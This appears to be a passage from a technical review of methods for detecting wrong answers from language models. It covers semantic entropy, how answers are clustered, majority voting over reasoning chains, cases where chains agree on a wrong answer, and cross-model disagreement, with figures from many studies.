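Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Such errors can put all the answers in one wrong cluster.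 In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of wrong answers with a single cluster ranged from 39% to 99% across datasets.

Semantic entropy is not meant to catch systematic reasoning failures. This matters a great deal for reasoning models, because people use them mainly on problems where such failures are likely. The 0.790 figure is still a fair measure of overall error detection, because the test counted every wrong answer, including the kinds the method was not meant to catch.

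Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for an error that persists under every rewording and sampling setting they try. They call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". Their use of "confabulation" is nearly the opposite of the 2024 meaning, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. This report uses the 2024 meaning.

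### Errors in the grouping step

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the grouping was too fine. Asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The entailment test put the year and the full date in separate groups, so the method flagged a confabulation even though the model's answer was correct.

This kind of split seems to be common. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested comparison methods on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When both answers were correct and differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, the NLI model gave them a mean similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means equivalent, so it tends to separate answers that should be grouped. Sentence embeddings, which turn each text into a vector so that similar texts lie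 close together, made the opposite error. Changing only the key fact in an answer still left a mean similarity of 0.91 to the original, so embeddings can group "Paris" with "Madrid".

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to place correct answers close together and wrong ones further away. It reads each answer with its question, and processes each answer once instead of once per pair. Using it in existing methods raised the mean AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest baseline. A simpler precaution is to prompt for answers of a fixed length and form, which removes much of the variation before any comparison.

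Entailment is the wrong relation to test when grouping mathematical answers. In strict logic, any two true theorems imply each other, and so do any two false statements, so 15 and 17 would count as equivalent if both were wrong answers to the same problem. An NLI model does not apply strict logic, but its training on ordinary sentences doesn't teach it that (x − 1)(x + 1) equals x² − 1. A symbolic comparison directly tests whether two answers are equal. The good SVAMP result doesn't establish that entailment works for mathematical expressions, since SVAMP answers are mostly plain numbers. *SeSE* (2025) found that SVAMP questions usually produced only one or two clusters.

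### Comparing programs

On code, NLI models tend to put too many answers in the same cluster. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, sampling ten programs per problem. The NLI model put nearly all the programs for a problem in one cluster. On Python, semantic entropy then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models. They next asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs, and computed the entropy over the new clusters. The AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python, and was 0.67 to 0.84 on SQL and 0.63 to 0.70 on Java. When they shuffled the order of the programs, the AUROC typically varied over a range of two to four points.

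Running the programs is a more direct way to compare them. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs them on a set of test inputs and puts two programs in the same cluster if all their outputs match. The inputs have to expose differences between the programs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) looks for such inputs by starting with all programs in one cluster and picking two from the largest cluster. A language model then writes a test meant to tell the two apart, and any cluster whose members give different results is split. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths with variables in place of particular inputs.

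Running two programs on test inputs can prove that they differ but not that they are equivalent, so weak tests group different programs together and make the entropy too low. The language-model judge mostly made the opposite error, which makes the entropy too high. More than 93% of its groupings were pure, but it wrongly separated 10% to 18% of Python responses. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available, and using the judge when they aren't.

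### Partial agreement and long answers

Hard clustering treats any two answers as either identical or completely different in meaning. Several later methods use degrees of similarity instead. Kernel language entropy builds a matrix from pairwise similarities, scales it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and takes the entropy of the eigenvalues. If the similarities are all 0 or 1 and form clean clusters, a simple version that uses the similarity matrix directly gives ordinary semantic entropy.

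In the ice example, suppose the test splits the five density answers into 3 and 2 but gives the two parts a similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are then about 0.57, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, and the entropy is 1.10 nats. The correct grouping gives 0.90 and a full split gives 1.32, so the mistake raises the entropy by less than a full split would.

Graded methods do only modestly better than semantic entropy in practice. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, with four models, three sets of open-ended questions and five samples per question, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.761. Kernel language entropy and two other graded methods based on entailment scored about 0.78. For programs, *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) defines the distance between two clusters as the average difference in their results over the test inputs. Two programs that run without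 errors and disagree on one input in a hundred are therefore 0.01 apart.

Long answers are harder to group by meaning, since two biographies can agree on a birthplace and disagree on a profession. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. This average detected false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was true.

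Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a weakness in scoring claims this way. In long answers from four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later errors outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the model treating its earlier error as given and building on it with confidence.

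### Tests on reasoning models

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) attributes the success of semantic entropy to the extra computation that sampling requires, not to clustering or entropy. In an experiment with DeepSeek-R1-32B where both methods used about 200 tokens, the confidence the model stated after one longer chain did about as well as semantic entropy on factual questions. That is very few tokens for a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for chains of thousands of tokens.

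In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.717 across the three question sets on GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, compared with 0.776 on the other three models. Kernel language entropy reached 0.744 on GPT-5-mini. The gap between GPT-5-mini and the other models is suggestive but uncertain, partly because GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the 500 CoQA questions correctly, leaving only about 25 errors.

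The code experiments include Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model. On Python, entropy over groups of functionally equivalent programs had an AUROC of 0.829 for this model. The share of samples equivalent to the original program had an AUROC of 0.826. Nearly all the improvement over the NLI version therefore came from judging equivalence better rather than from using entropy instead of a share.

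## What it means when the chains disagree

A low vote share can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. For example, running more chains measures the split more precisely but doesn't clarify an ambiguous question.

### Causes of a split vote

Chains may disagree because the question has more than one reasonable reading. A model asked how many days there are between 3 March and 10 March may answer 7 in some chains, by subtracting the dates, and 6 in others, by counting only the days strictly in between. Each answer is right under one reading, so the disagreement is a sign that the question is ambiguously worded.

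The chains may also diverge at a hard step. Suppose a probability problem turns on whether two events are independent. Chains that assume independence reach one answer and the rest reach another, even if they agree on everything else. *Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) finds where chains diverge by grouping finished chains by final answer and aligning their steps. The divergence may come early. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that the sharpest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through the text and had faded by 20%, which is consistent with models choosing a strategy early. But it compared different models, not chains from one model. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of observations, chains that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps.

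Truncation affects the vote less directly, by leaving only the chains that finished, which may favor a quick but wrong method. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, asked models to answer from their unfinished chains, but such an answer may be a guess. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gave no answer to 51.2% of the questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. After five runs per question, 32.2% still had no answer. If every question had been equally likely to exhaust the limit, all five runs would have failed on only 3.5% of them, so the failures must be concentrated on particular questions.

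A formatting mismatch, such as 0.5 against 1/2, can also split the count when the answers agree.

Finally, the model may lack a fact that the answer depends on. Asked for the year of an obscure treaty, it may give 1831, 1834 and 1838 in three runs, each time stating the year without deriving it. But missing knowledge doesn't always make the chains disagree. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested a rule that abstains when samples disagree. With Llama 3.3 70B, at least 83% of the answers the rule rejected were wrong, but it caught no more than 7% of the errors. Asking the question in different ways and comparing the answers caught more.

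### Finding the cause

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Check the parsing. Compare the raw final answers with the extracted ones, and count the chains that hit the token limit. Sometimes the split disappears here.
2. Read one chain per answer. With votes of 6, 2 and 1, that means three chains instead of nine. Look for the first step where they make incompatible claims. Two defensible readings of the question suggest ambiguity. A faulty calculation or assumption suggests a hard step, and different facts stated without support suggest missing knowledge.
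3. Rephrase the question and sample again. If spelling out each reading makes the chains agree on a different answer each time, the question was ambiguous. If the same two answers keep competing under every wording, a hard step is more likely.
4. Resample with a larger token limit if some chains didn't finish. Either rerun all the chains or let the unfinished ones continue. Replacing only the unfinished chains would leave too many short ones in the sample.

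These signs are only suggestive. For example, two chains can reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes, so checking one chain per answer may miss a mistake.

Rephrasing the question can also provide a confidence score. Wang and Zhang explain that repeating a fixed question measures the spread of the outputs, while rewording it also measures how sensitive the model is to its input. One method in their benchmark, SPUQ, uses four rewordings along with the original question and gives more weight to answers from rewordings closer to the original. Its mean AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.776, slightly above semantic entropy and slightly below the best sampling-based method, which scored 0.783. Rewording therefore ranks answers about as well as plain resampling, so the main reason to use it here is to find out why the chains disagree.

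### Whether to trust the plurality answer

Suppose a chain reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The remaining 20% of chains scatter over other answers, no two of them alike. A single chain is right 30% of the time, but a large vote is almost never right. The table shows how often the vote finds the right answer, with ties broken at random, alongside the opposite case, where the right answer has 50% and its rival 30%:

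| Chains | Right answer 30%, rival 50% | Right answer 50%, rival 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 9 | 25% | 75% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

The votes look alike whether the plurality answer is correct or is a wrong answer that the model tends to repeat. If these two cases were equally common, the plurality answer from 40 chains would be right half the time. The same votes would be more trustworthy from a model that rarely repeats one wrong answer.

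*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It sampled 64 chains per question from each of two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-chain vote with that of a single chain. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy across all questions rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

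Voting can hurt most questions and still raise average accuracy, because a question can't lose more accuracy than it had. Suppose a single chain gets three questions right 20% of the time, each with a more popular wrong answer, and two others right 60% of the time. A majority vote over many chains gets the first three wrong and the other two right. Accuracy falls on three of the five questions, but the average rises from 36% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the worst loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

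Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and registered them before analyzing the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. These rates include questions where accuracy fell by only a fraction of a point, so they measure how often voting lowers accuracy, not by how much. Llama's single-chain accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the more informative case.

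Vote share gave little warning on these questions:

| Vote share | Plurality right, Qwen | Plurality right, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were noticeably more reliable only when a large majority of chains agreed, and Llama's weren't even then. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the plurality answer of eight chains if at least six agreed, and otherwise used 64 chains. With this rule, Qwen's accuracy was 0.368, practically the same as using 64 chains for every question. Choosing the best number of chains for each question with hindsight would have given 0.486, although that figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the same samples to choose the number and to score it.

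It isn't clear how far this applies to reasoning models. Bahuguna tried to test three of them through an API, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens. Wrong answers that compete strongly with the correct one may be more common in reasoning models, since Althoubi found that turning reasoning on makes wrong answers match more often.

On average, though, voting helps reasoning models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested three of them in 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a vote over five chains raised accuracy in every one, by 6.0 points on average. Accuracy could still have fallen on individual questions. Part of the gain came from having spare chains when others hit the token limit. Qwen3.6-plus, which never ran out of tokens, gained 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the other two models.

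When the chains disagree, a system that has to answer should still return the most common answer, which is more accurate on average than a single chain's. Working out how far to trust it requires testing on questions with known answers.

### Different chains that reach the same answer

Chains can also disagree without splitting the vote. Write Z for everything the model writes in one run, including the final answer, and Y for that answer. Since Z contains Y, nothing about Y is uncertain once Z is known, so H(Y | Z) = 0. Expanding the joint entropy of Z and Y in both orders then gives

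H(Z) = H(Y) + H(Z | Y)

Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *GRAPHEVAL* to show that a vote ignores H(Z | Y), the variety among chains that end in the same answer, because the vote depends only on Y. If a model has four equally likely chains and all of them end in 12, the vote share is 1, H(Y) is 0 and H(Z | Y) is 2 bits. If the model writes the same chain every time, the vote share is still 1 and H(Y) is still 0, but H(Z | Y) falls to 0.

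The identity proves that the vote discards information, but not that this information helps predict errors. Counting whole chains doesn't recover the information, because two long chains are almost never identical. The estimate of H(Z) from K chains is therefore nearly always log K, and the estimate of H(Z | Y) is then log K − H(Y), which depends only on the votes. To get information beyond the votes, a method has to recognize when steps in different chains mean the same thing.

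When chains reach the same answer through different reasoning, researchers interpret the differences in two ways. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) assume in *All Roads Lead to Rome* that an answer is more likely to be right if many different chains lead to it. Revalor and colleagues treat differences between the chains as a sign that the model has no stable argument and may have reached the answer by luck.

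Zhang, Shu and colleagues split each chain into steps and use another model to identify equivalent steps in different chains. Their most successful score, PathWeight, merges these steps and weights each merged step by the number of original steps in it. A path's score is the product of its weights, and an answer's confidence is the total score of its paths divided by the total for all paths. Suppose two chains reach 12 through the same two steps, while two others reach 15 through steps that no other chain shares. The path to 12 scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the two paths to 15 score 1 each. The vote is tied, but PathWeight gives 12 a confidence of 4/6, or 0.67. PathWeight therefore favors answers whose routes overlap, even though the method starts from the idea that diverse routes support an answer.

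On MATH-500, PathWeight had an AUROC of 0.815 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.753 for vote share, and 0.840 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.793. It also beat vote share on a set of science and engineering questions and a set of logic problems. These gains are substantial, but both models are small and neither is a reasoning model. In Wang and Zhang's later benchmark, PathWeight was relatively weak on open-ended questions. They suggest that it remains sensitive to how chains express their steps, even when the chains support the same answer.

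Revalor and colleagues turn each chain into a graph of facts and the dependencies between them, then measure uncertainty by the average distance between graphs. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) earlier used the variance of the distances instead, which is zero when all the graphs are equally far apart, even if the distances are large.

Both studies compare their uncertainty scores with faithfulness (how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning), not correctness. One test of faithfulness gives the model only part of its reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so the correlation should be negative. On GSM8K, Da and colleagues found correlations from −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B to +0.12 for Phi-4. Revalor and colleagues found a negative correlation in 16 of 18 combinations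 of model and benchmark, but the median for each model was only between −0.13 and −0.19. Their score also can't detect a wrong consensus when every chain repeats the same argument, because the chains' graphs are then nearly identical.

The same graphs can also be used to choose an answer. Revalor and colleagues take the answer from the chain most similar to the others, instead of the most common answer. In their example, a laptop has 2% of its battery left, a charger is available, and the user needs to keep working. Three of the five chains use faulty arguments to conclude that the user should first dim the screen. The other two, whose reasoning is nearly identical to each other's, conclude that the user should plug in the charger. A majority vote selects dimming the screen, while the chain most similar to the others gives the right answer.

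Results on real benchmarks were mixed. The rule lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9.0 points on medical exam questions, but it improved a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on five of six benchmarks. When only one of the two rules gave the right answer, the reasoning behind it was sound 71.8% of the time for the central chain and 46.9% for the vote. Similarity between chains may therefore be a better indicator of sound reasoning than of a correct answer. The chains in the main experiments had only three to six steps, far fewer than a reasoning model normally writes.

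*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* has some evidence for each reading. A model ranks its own five solutions by comparing pairs of them, and repeats this five times with different pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, accuracy tended to be lower when the rankings changed between repetitions (a rank correlation of −0.37) and higher when several solutions remained close competitors (0.42). The second result could mean that several good routes lead to the answer, or that correct solutions are hard to rank against each other.

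Adding the ranking signals to answer entropy improved a measure of selective answering by up to 13.4 points on mathematics, but lowered it by 9.7 points for Claude on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, the model's rankings barely favored any solution over another, whether or not the solutions were correct. The study counted a question as reliable only if all five solutions were correct. Answer entropy is always zero on such questions, so its perfect AUROC on some benchmarks follows partly from this definition.

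Intermediate results can help decide which interpretation fits a particular question. If one chain reaches 204 by listing cases and another by a formula, and their intermediate values are consistent, that is some evidence for the answer, because separate mistakes would have had to produce the same number. It is weaker than independent evidence, since both chains may have misread the question in the same way. If one chain takes the side of a triangle to be 12 and another takes it to be 17, at least one of them contains an error, even if both end in 204.

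## When the chains agree on a wrong answer

A wrong consensus occurs when most or all of the chains for a question reach the same incorrect answer. Suppose all ten chains for one problem answer 204, which is right, and all ten chains for another answer 75, which is wrong. On both problems the vote share is 1, the margin is 1 and the entropy is 0. Any score that depends only on the vote counts is the same for both, so no threshold on that score can accept 204 and reject 75.

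This also limits AUROC. An error on which every chain agrees already has the highest possible score, so a correct answer can tie with it but not score higher. Ties count half, so if the only errors included are unanimous ones, AUROC is half the share of correct answers that are also unanimous. If 90% of correct answers are unanimous, it is 0.45. It can't exceed 0.5, the value for random guessing, and it falls below that if any correct answer has a dissenting chain, because that answer scores lower than a unanimous error.

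### How common these errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in every sample. To find these errors, the researchers took a model's most likely answer to each question, kept the wrong ones, and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They required the entailment test from semantic entropy to judge all 16 responses equivalent. This definition is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time.

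The test covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As model size increased, a growing share of the remaining errors were therefore ones that comparing the chains' answers can't detect.

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. Across four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest. The low figures follow largely from the definition, since an error with one cluster of answers has zero entropy. Two of the eight low figures are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy calculation probably used separate samples or token probabilities. The definition constrains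 the other methods less, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the answer's token probabilities and from 0.76 to 0.63 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Trained probes also lost accuracy, though less.

AUROC is an average over errors, so a high overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, 5 of them self-consistently, and semantic entropy has the two AUROCs above. The overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. If a larger model makes the same 5 self-consistent errors but only 5 others, accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, but the AUROC falls to 0.67 because agreement among the larger model's chains is less useful for identifying its wrong answers.

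None of these models is a reasoning model, and the questions mostly test recall. The low temperature also makes unanimity more likely. The study therefore doesn't measure how often long reasoning chains agree on a wrong answer.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, training data and much else, so comparing two models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Bahuguna tried switching a hosted model's reasoning mode on and off instead, but the provider ignored the setting. Althoubi used Qwen3, whose open weights support both modes through a flag in the prompt template. Changing the flag added or removed the reasoning chain while the weights, question, sampling settings and grader stayed the same.

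Althoubi did this for the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and added two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately gives eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in all. The problems came from the benchmarks MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test covering many subjects.

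The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n chains are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose five of eight chains are wrong and four of those give the same answer. Then C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten pairs of wrong chains match. The other three chains are right, so the shared wrong answer wins the vote 4–3. If the five wrong chains had split 2–2–1, C would be 0.2 and the right answer would win with three votes. Three chains are right in both cases, so the result of the vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

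Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

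The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. The answer format affected the index even more than reasoning did. With reasoning on, two wrong answers matched only about a fifth to a quarter of the time on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but about three quarters of the time on the multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among the wrong options would make them match 1/3 of the time on GPQA Diamond and 1/9 of the time on MMLU-Pro.

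When Althoubi compared the two modes only on problems where both gave at least two wrong answers, the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. This restriction matters because the two modes could be failing on different problems. The 8B model had at least two wrong answers on only 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off, and those 25 may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers.

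The individual estimates are imprecise. On MATH-500 at 8B, the matched comparison rests on 21 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.075 to 0.238. Only three of the nine matched intervals exclude zero, so the evidence rests on the consistent direction of the differences, which come from only two sizes of one model family. Results from other models offer some support. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models had an index above 0.45 and the other four were below it, as Althoubi had predicted before running the analysis. On each multiple-choice test, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 possible pairings.

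Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the usable chains were right, because on these the vote is either already lost or can depend on how the errors are spread. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction varied widely. For the 8B model, the share fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

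These two effects work against each other. Multiplying the share of mostly-wrong problems by the collision index gives a rough estimate of the net result. This product is lower with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of problems. Reasoning therefore probably reduces the total number of wrong consensuses, while making each remaining error more likely to be a wrong consensus.

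This may explain why voting didn't become noticeably less useful. On MATH-500, going from one chain to eight gave about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy for both reasoning models and other models. Voting may have worked less well for reasoning models on harder problems. When one to three of the eight chains were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such problems to be confident in the difference.

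Agreement also remained a good overall signal, and answer entropy had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. Within Qwen3, agreement ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without for the 8B model, and 0.830 with reasoning and 0.893 without for the 32B model. Many errors still come with some disagreement, and an agreement score can catch those errors.

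### What happens above a high threshold

Anyone who accepts answers because they have a high vote share needs to know how often those answers are wrong, which AUROC doesn't measure. Ding measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course ran their assigned GPQA Diamond or AIME questions 50 times each at temperature 1, producing 265,000 samples.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's vote share was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, where a case is one student's 50 samples on one question. The plurality answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% interval: 40% to 56%), so about 37% of all cases were high-agreement errors. Since the plurality answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, roughly seven in ten of the model's errors would have passed a 0.8 threshold.

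The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions (52% against 48%), and its sampled answers agreed less, with a mean vote share of 0.82 compared with 0.89. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, while the share of cases above the threshold stayed at 59%. A prompt that encourages reasoning can therefore make high agreement a more reliable sign of a correct answer, at least in a model without reasoning training.

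These numbers shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models. GPT-4.1 is not trained to reason, and newer models replaced it long ago. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of the model answered. Ding later repeated part of the comparison on one recorded version, with 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of questions. Some of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers in the key, which would make a correct consensus look wrong.

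Ding also ran a small check on three newer Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. Each model answered 48 questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that threshold or higher was 20%. Both error rates come from a few dozen questions at most, but they suggest that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4.1.

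Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding sampled 50 answers to each of 48 GPQA questions in the original order and in each of two random orders. If a model chose by content, its most common answer should stay the same when the options are reordered. GPT-4.1's stayed the same in all three orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there, although D should be correct a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini, but with so few questions the intervals overlap.

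When chains agree on a wrong answer because the model favors a particular option letter, shuffling the options separately for each chain exposes the problem, since the votes then spread across different answers. Shuffling does not help when the model favors the wrong answer itself, whatever its position.

### Why independent chains agree

Chains can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing a particular wrong option, 50 independent chains will give it about 45 votes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the observed agreement such a fixed preference can reproduce in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

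They reanalyzed Ding's data, in which several students had often run the same question. For each run with a wrong plurality answer, they estimated how often the model chose each answer, using only the other runs of that question so that the run's own votes didn't affect the prediction. They then simulated new runs by drawing votes independently at those rates, kept those whose plurality answer was wrong, and compared that answer's average vote share in the simulated and real runs.

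On GPQA Diamond, the simulated vote share was 81% to 93% of the real one, depending on the model and prompt. On AIME it was 59% to 78%. When the simulation instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement across the two benchmarks. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the model favoring one wrong answer to each question.

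Differences between the students' prompts are a simpler explanation for the remaining agreement on AIME than chains within a run influencing each other. If one prompt leads the model toward 75 and another toward 90, averaging the two runs gives a weaker preference than either run had. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the remaining agreement.

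Their own experiment avoided this problem by using one fixed prompt. They tested five open-weight models on both benchmarks, with four runs per question and 32 votes per run. A fixed preference reproduced between 100% and 106% of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Some values exceed 100% because they estimated each preference from only three other runs. One model scored 22% on AIME, within GPT-4.1's range, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the contrast with GPT-4.1. But both the models and the sampling procedure changed, so the comparison can't rule out a real difference between GPT-4.1 and the other models.

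Separate chains with the same model, prompt and settings should give full coverage, because nothing passes from one chain to another. In the sum over chains, a wrong consensus means that p(a | x) is close to 1 for a wrong answer. The simulation can't explain why the model prefers that answer. The model may have learned a false fact, made a tempting but invalid assumption, or misread the question in a predictable way.

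### Asking a different model

If one model has a strong preference for a wrong answer, a different model may not share it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. They measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, and how similar they are to answers from other models. A model that agrees with itself but not with the others gets a high uncertainty score:

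self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model term = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

total = self-disagreement + cross-model term = 1 − average similarity to other models' answers

Suppose all of a model's chains answer 15, while one of four other models answers 15 and the other three answer 12. If matching answers have similarity 1 and different answers have similarity 0, the model's self-disagreement is 0 and the combined score is 0.75. The combined score equals the model's average disagreement with the other models because the model's similarity to itself cancels out.

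The main experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. The researchers compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model, so both methods used ten answers. The total score had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German to English. Among the 5% of answers on which the models agreed with themselves most, where self-disagreement can't help identify errors, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

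For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still a poor signal.

The gain was small on GSM8K, the task closest to the problems people give to reasoning models. When the system declined to answer the most uncertain 10% of questions, accuracy on the rest was 53.3% with the total score and 54.0% with self-disagreement alone. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute weak results on some tasks to models wording correct answers differently. Comparing only the final answers extracted from a reasoning model's output removes these differences. None of the models in the main experiments was a reasoning model, so it isn't clear how much that would help.

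Evidence from other tasks also supports using a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose using one to detect errors that a model's own confidence misses. In the experiments in *FORUM* (2026), models had to locate a described object in an image. When a model's answer was stable under resampling but other models contradicted it, that answer was right only 33.3% of the time. With three models from different families, an answer that only one of them gave was right 31% of the time, compared with 60% when two agreed and 85% when all three did.

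### When different models share the error

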